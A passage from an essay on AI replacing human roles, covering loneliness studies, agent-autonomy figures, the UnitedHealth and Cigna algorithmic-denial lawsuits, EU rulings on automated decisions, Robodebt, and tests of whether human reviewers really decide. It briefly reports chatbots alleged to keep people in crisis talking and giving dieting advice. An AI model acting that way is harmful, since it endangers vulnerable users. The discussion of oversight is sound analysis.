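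People who only want to play the games have gained, since they may get a working version in weeks instead of years. The volunteers wanted the game too, but they also wanted to rebuild it themselves, together. Producing the code faster doesn't meet that need, and a subsidiarity test based only on who could rebuild the game best would miss it. The evidence is one creator's announcement, though, and nobody has counted how many volunteers stopped or recorded what they do now.

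### Companions and loneliness

People who seek personal support may mainly need another person's company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup carried out the survey online with a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes Gault's report.

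About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. If 33 per cent had an AI companion, at least 26 per cent of the whole sample must have had both. That is about four in five companion users, or more, so few of them can have been using AI because they had nobody.

The link with loneliness does not show that companions make people lonely, because a survey taken at one moment cannot separate that explanation from others. Lonely people have more reason to look for a companion, and something else, such as moving to a new town, could lead to both loneliness and companion use. The link could appear even if companions reduced loneliness. Suppose that lonely teenagers score 8 out of 10 for loneliness and that talking to an AI companion lowers this to 7, while other teenagers, who never use one, score 4. Companion users would still be lonelier than the others, although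 the companion had helped them.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, either for two weeks or for only one day, assigned at random. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. This is a small change, which would move an average person to about the 46th percentile of loneliness if scores follow a bell curve. The two-week group also met more people in person, and 7.7 per cent of their written answers mentioned asking somebody for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

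This is the best direct evidence of displacement in everyday life, because most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks and not for company. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet can apparently have social benefits that neither person intended. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. By then, however, 34 per cent of the one-day group and 24 per cent of the two-week group had dropped out, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being.

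The experiment provides little evidence about AI companions. It excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which probably ruled out many of those who rely on it most. For a teenager who has nobody else to talk to at night, taking the assistant away might have the opposite effect.

### Who acts in deployed systems

These experiments assign people to work with or without AI, but people usually decide for themselves how much to hand over. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

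Google DeepMind's figures seem to support the opposite view. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code in October 2026, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The two figures measure different things and could both be true of the same office. A programmer who types one sentence of guidance has steered the change, even if the AI agent writes every line. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the programmer has formal authority, but the records do not show how much real authority the programmer has. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. The doubled success rate suggests that the first explanation accounts for much of the decline, but to rule out the second, somebody would have to plant known errors and see who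 caught them.

Usage records also omit whoever would otherwise have done the work. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to see whether people without programming experience could direct the agent through technical work. A shopkeeper who builds a booking page this way loses no programming skill, because he had none, and gains some independence. But a freelancer who used to build such pages may have lost a customer, and the log would not show whether that happened. Both companies also sell AI, and their engineers know far more about it than hospital staff would.

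### When help never comes

Withholding AI can also leave a need unmet. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they had AI. That is slightly more than the six patients per hundred whose adenomas the Polish doctors may have missed after getting used to AI. A hospital that kept AI from its trainees to protect their skill would accept a likely harm to patients now to avoid a loss of skill that the Norwegian trial did not find. AI made no measurable difference for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so working without it would have done their patients little harm.

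In other work, a ban hurts more experienced people instead. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study 36,000 people on the programming site GitHub. According to the summary of their results in *AI and jobs* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Early chatbots made many mistakes that a beginner would miss, so this pattern may no longer hold. Still, it shows that a rule for withholding AI has to consider the particular task and person, as the insufficiency test does.

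A different kind of abandonment happens when an AI system responds first and no human is available to take over. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its helpline, which was staffed by people. It had also offered a chatbot called Tessa, but took it offline just before the closure because it had given dieting advice, as NPR reported at the time. For a while the charity offered neither, so displacing the human service had led directly to abandonment. Families have since alleged in lawsuits that other chatbots kept people in crisis talking when they needed human help.

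Nobody knows how common such failures are. Researchers can retest a doctor who has lost a skill, but when a person gives up on a chatbot and calls nobody, the only record is often of a finished conversation. The larger number of studies on lost skill is therefore not evidence that displacement does more harm.

A missed cancer or a night without help can do permanent damage to someone who never agreed to the risk. The losses of individual skill in these studies are mostly small and may be reversible with practice. This difference is a strong reason to offer AI help where the alternative is no help, and to protect skill in less drastic ways, such as hints for students or days without AI for doctors. Institutions are harder to restore than individual skill. Once a helpline has dismissed its staff or a forum has lost the people who answered questions, bringing back one person achieves little,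 because each depended on the others being there.

We can infer from these cases that an organisation should be quicker to add an AI service than to close the human one beside it. The hospital's agent could book care tonight for a patient who has nobody to ring, while the town kept its care office open through months when few people called. A daughter who had stopped making the calls could probably relearn how to make them in an afternoon, but a closed care office would have to hire staff and find carers before it could help anyone.

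## Lawsuits and statutes about machines deciding in place of people

An organisation that voluntarily keeps people in a role can also remove them, so anyone who wants a person to decide needs a promise or a law that a court will enforce. Patients have begun to sue over such promises and laws. The two best-known American lawsuits, both against health insurers, have continued despite attempts to dismiss them, but neither has gone to trial.

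### The promise in Gene Lokken's policy

In 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Lokken's insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

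His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies let a program called nH Predict make coverage decisions in place of physicians. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth applied the estimate regardless of what the treating physician recommended, and that staff who deviated from it risked being fired.

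The policy documents stated that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and they did not mention AI. That wording reserved coverage decisions for people, no matter how accurate the software was.

Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) let two of the patients' seven claims against UnitedHealth go ahead. Medicare members normally have to complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim waived the requirement because the patients alleged that UnitedHealth made the appeal impossible to complete, by issuing a new denial after each successful appeal and paying the few claims that came near the final stage. A judge has to treat the allegations as true at this point in a case, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

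The Medicare Act also overrides state law on matters that federal standards already cover. Five claims failed for this reason, including one for insurance bad faith and three under the laws of Oregon, Minnesota and California. To decide them, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's denials, or the way it reached them, were reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because the court can decide them just by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what it had promised.

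The patients can therefore sue over who made the decision, but not over whether it was reasonable. This means the judge does not have to make the kind of comparison that the Court of Justice has reviewed so lightly in subsidiarity cases. But the protection depends on the wording of the insurer's own policy, which UnitedHealth could presumably change next year. Federal rules separately require a physician or another suitable professional to review a case before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, but under this ruling patients cannot use state law to enforce that requirement.

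*An Algorithm Denied Gene Lokken's Care. Pope Leo Named the Pattern* connects the case to subsidiarity and to Leo XIV's encyclical. The connection is reasonable, since a distant company overruled the people treating Lokken. But the essay states as fact that no doctor at the insurer made the decision, which the parties dispute. It also suggests that the software may have been medically right, because people of 91 rarely need rehabilitation, and that a nursing facility may still have been the only humane place for Lokken to stay. If so, a medically correct denial would have left him without care unless somebody else had a duty to provide it.

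### Planning tool or decision-maker

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. It says that if a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians, reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict.

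On this account, the coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help set the dates on which they review whether the patient still needs to stay. The program could influence the outcome considerably through those dates, even if a physician makes every denial. Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. The patient then has to justify staying just before his predicted discharge, while a patient with an estimate of 30 days would not be reviewed for another two weeks.

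Incentives could have a similar effect. Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict projected. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours of leeway on a projected stay of 20 days. They would have more room to judge individual cases if it applied to the average across many patients.

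The patients also cite a figure often repeated as a "90 per cent error rate". Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 denials might include thousands of mistakes or hardly any. UnitedHealth disputes the figures. Even if they are correct, they measure the quality of the decisions, and the surviving claims are about who made them.

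The patients can claim one kind of damages without showing that a denial was wrong. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), their lawyers argue that members paid premiums for human review and received a cheaper service, so everyone in the class overpaid. This argument is close to the self-government reading of subsidiarity because it values a decision by a person apart from its accuracy. But the remedy would be money, and a person would still not have decided the patient's claim.

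### The evidence that the judge ordered

In March 2026, a magistrate judge settled a long dispute over which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. The table shows the main rulings in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to supplant physicians, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
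| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | Records and members' names of its AI Review Board, and government investigations into AI in decisions on care after hospital | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Money | Savings it expected on such care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |

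Withholding the source code probably does little to weaken the patients' case. Records of pay and discipline are much more informative than the code about whether a medical director felt free to approve an eighteenth day, because the code could show only how nH Predict arrived at 17.

The order also covers the period from January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the patients can compare the company's practice before and after that. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the change. A rise that large suggests that the new arrangement mattered, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with its software, and any of them could have caused it.

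According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth on 1 September 2026 to amend its answer to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. Under that doctrine, customers generally cannot win damages by challenging a price that a regulator has approved. The defence could defeat the overpayment theory, but the judge only gave permission to raise it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, notes that no judge has certified the case as a class action.

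The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting class certification and 6 December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In September the judge asked both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may be later. Lokken will have been dead for more than four years by then, and such delays severely limit any right that patients can enforce only by suing.

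### A doctor who only pushes the button

The case against Cigna is different because Cigna's doctors did approve the denials. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) concerns PxDx, which the patients describe as an algorithm for reviewing claims. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the system.

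Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument. According to Courthouse News, he held that Cigna's reading of the plan, which let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion. The patients could therefore pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully on members' behalf, although Drozd dismissed some of their other claims.

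This is the clearest judicial statement so far that signing a decision does not count as performing a reserved task, but it is a ruling on allegations, and Cigna (2025) denies even that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* repeats a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the report misleading and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how and when it uses the system.

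The patients had until 15 October 2026 to request class certification. The two sides will exchange arguments about certification until late February 2027, under the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The obvious way around this right is to have software produce a number and a person announce the result.

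The Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

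The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice did not say how heavily a decision must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. It also did not ban such scores, since Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, consent and national law.

By analogy, a patient suing under the SCHUFA rule would have to prove only that the physician drew strongly on nH Predict's estimate, not that no physician approved the denial. Even that would be disputed, since UnitedHealth says its medical directors do not rely on the program at all.

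A second ruling, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, dealt with what explanation a person is owed. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

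The American magistrate judge and the European judges both put little value on the formula. The patient on the ward would find it more useful than the formula to learn that the hospital's agent would have left the booking to her daughter if the daughter had recorded one phone call.

### Robodebt

Australian officials used to investigate mismatches between the earnings that people on benefits reported and those the tax office recorded, sometimes by contacting employers. From 2015, under the scheme known as Robodebt, the government replaced much of this work with an automated calculation, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

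The main method spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her total of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

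The government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that averages alone could not establish a debt. By then, according to the federal judge who approved a later settlement, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It repaid roughly A$750 million that it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

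The Robodebt remedy is far larger than any patient has won from an insurer, but it did not enforce a rule about who must decide. Australian social security law already allowed computers to make decisions. Robodebt was unlawful because averaging someone's income could not show that they owed a debt, and it would also have been unlawful if clerks had done the averaging by hand. Staff mattered in practice because they could ring an employer and find out when the work stopped. The compensation came years late and did not restore the investigations that might have prevented the debts.

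### Tasks that statutes reserve for people

Legislators have tried several ways of keeping a person involved.

| Rule | Role it gives to people | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Where a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest it. | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, override it and stop it. | Originally August 2026, now later |
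| California, Senate Bill 1120 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. | January 2025 |
| Illinois, House Bill 1806 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave therapeutic decisions to AI. | August 2025 |

The two American laws reserve tasks for people, while the European ones mostly do not. Article 22 allows human review to come after the automated decision, in which case the person affected has to know about the decision and object to it. Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision, as long as people with suitable training and authority can intervene.

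The dates and wording of the European rules are also changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Courts have therefore had little chance to interpret Article 14.

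The package would also change the contract exception in Article 22. At present, a company may rely on the exception only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract, and a customer can argue that it isn't because a person could have decided. The Commission proposed that the exception should apply whether or not a person could have made the decision. This would remove something like subsidiarity's insufficiency test, since a company would no longer have to consider whether people could do the job.

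Tunheim's reasoning suggests that California's law might do nothing for Medicare Advantage patients like Lokken, even though it looks like a remedy for the patients in both lawsuits. If the federal Act overrides state rules on how Medicare Advantage insurers decide about coverage, it probably overrides this law as well.

The California rule applies only to refusals and delays, so software may still approve care without a physician. UnitedHealth says its own procedure works the same way. This makes sense for an insurer, whose most likely mistake is to refuse too much. It would work badly for the hospital's agent, which could decide in the daughter's place by approving and booking care too readily.

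Illinois goes further than the others. A therapist there may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make a treatment plan that the therapist hasn't reviewed. The fine for a breach can reach US$10,000. The law applies however good the software becomes, so courts don't have to compare a chatbot with a therapist. But the law does not add any therapists, and someone who cannot get an appointment may use a general-purpose chatbot instead of one designed for therapy, or get no help.

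### Passing the task to somebody else

Most of these disputes involve an organisation that accepted a task and then, allegedly, passed it to a machine. The common law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. Under one of its old rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only with the consent of the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. Consent can be implied, for example by the custom of a trade. In an emergency, an agent who cannot reach the principal may also have to bring in someone else to protect the principal's interests. In either case, the first agent normally answers to the principal for what the subagent does.

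In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies these ideas to AI. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn US$100,000 into US$1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks whether the agent may hand parts of the work to other agents, human or artificial. Kolt treats delegation as one of four classic agency problems, along with unequal information, the limits of the agent's authority, and loyalty. Agency law helps identify what could go wrong, but Kolt doubts that its usual remedies will be enough. Monitoring and penalties may work poorly on systems that act at superhuman speed and make decisions people cannot interpret.

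The rule is more useful as a standard for the company that runs an AI agent, and as a guide to what a user has authorised, because it cannot simply bind the agent itself. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so there is no agent to punish or subagent to sue. This suggests that the daughter's assistant could ring the agencies she listed, but would need her permission before letting another agent choose among them. If the carer cancelled at nine on Friday night and the daughter didn't answer, the assistant could book cover for the night and tell her, but could not sign a six-month contract on the same grounds. Restricting the assistant's permissions could enforce much of this automatically.

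In the insurance cases, if physicians promised to decide and nH Predict or PxDx decided instead, the insurer passed on the task without the consent of the members who were relying on a physician. Members might well agree to automatic approvals, which do them no harm, but few would knowingly agree to automatic denials.

### A signature without a judgement

A human oversight rule may achieve little even when officials comply with it perfectly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they share the flawed assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people often cannot. The policies may also do harm, because a government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. The earlier results on fake hotel reviews support Green's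 argument, since people with the final decision did worse than the AI system alone.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm or a form of oversight for it, Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by testing that the oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. This puts the burden of proof on the agency and allows the debate to happen while the proposal can still be rejected.

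The supervisors may also end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When the autopilot disconnected, pilots who had grown used to automation suddenly had to fly the plane themselves, and they received much of the public blame.

In a later, less clear-cut case, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. The driver could have braked but was not paying attention. However, Uber had assigned one person to watch the road for hours while a machine drove, which people are known to do badly, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Blaming the driver was therefore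 partly fair, but it let Uber avoid too much of the blame.

There are good replies to Green and Elish. Reserving a decision for licensed physicians gives them a reason to refuse to sign what they have not read, because they could lose their careers. People can also review decisions well under the right conditions. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials, and that more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. These patients probably had stronger cases than most, and many supplied new evidence, but the results show that a second review can change many decisions. A patient may also reasonably want somebody who can hear her reasons and answer for the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

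These replies work for a reviewer who has time, independent information and the power to disagree without being punished, but they do not justify a rule that a name on a form can satisfy. A discharge manager who must approve forty bookings but has time to check only three should be responsible for choosing which three, and the hospital should be responsible for the other thirty-seven.

### Proving who decided

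A patient who receives a denial letter cannot see how the insurer reached the decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that some insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the claims in question, and that this can be hard to disprove. The following list is an inference from the two insurance cases, the SCHUFA ruling and the criticisms of oversight, and no court has prescribed it.

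| Evidence | Sign that the machine decided | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Log of each case | The reviewer never opened the patient's records before signing. | The reviewer read them in another system. |
| Time per decision | Reviewers spend seconds on cases that need medical judgement. | The cases failed for a simple reason, such as a duplicate claim. |
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never depart from the recommendation. | The recommendations are nearly always right. |
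| Timing of denials | Denials cluster on the day the software projected. | Patients really do recover at about that time. |
| Pay and discipline | Staff suffer for departing from the software. | Managers punished careless departures only. |
| Results of appeals | A fresh reviewer reverses most denials. | Patients appealed the strongest cases or added evidence. |

No single item is enough to show that reviewers are deciding. A low override rate is ambiguous, as is the falling number of interventions in Claude Code, and planted errors would again help to clarify it. If an auditor added 50 wrong recommendations to the real ones, with safeguards so that no patient was harmed, reviewers would be deciding if they caught 45 of them but not if they caught only two.

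It would be better still to have some reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation. If they denied 20 per cent of requests, while colleagues who saw the recommendation denied 40 per cent of similar ones, the software would be changing a large share of the results. That would be strong evidence of heavy reliance in the SCHUFA sense, even if every reviewer believed they had decided independently.

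Nearly all of this evidence belongs to the organisation, and a patient can obtain it only after years of litigation, if at all. A legislature could require insurers and hospitals to keep these records, and let courts presume that the machine decided when an organisation cannot produce them. This presumption would put the burden on the stronger party, as the German constitution does with the federation. An honest insurer could easily rebut it, since a physician who has really reviewed a case leaves notes.
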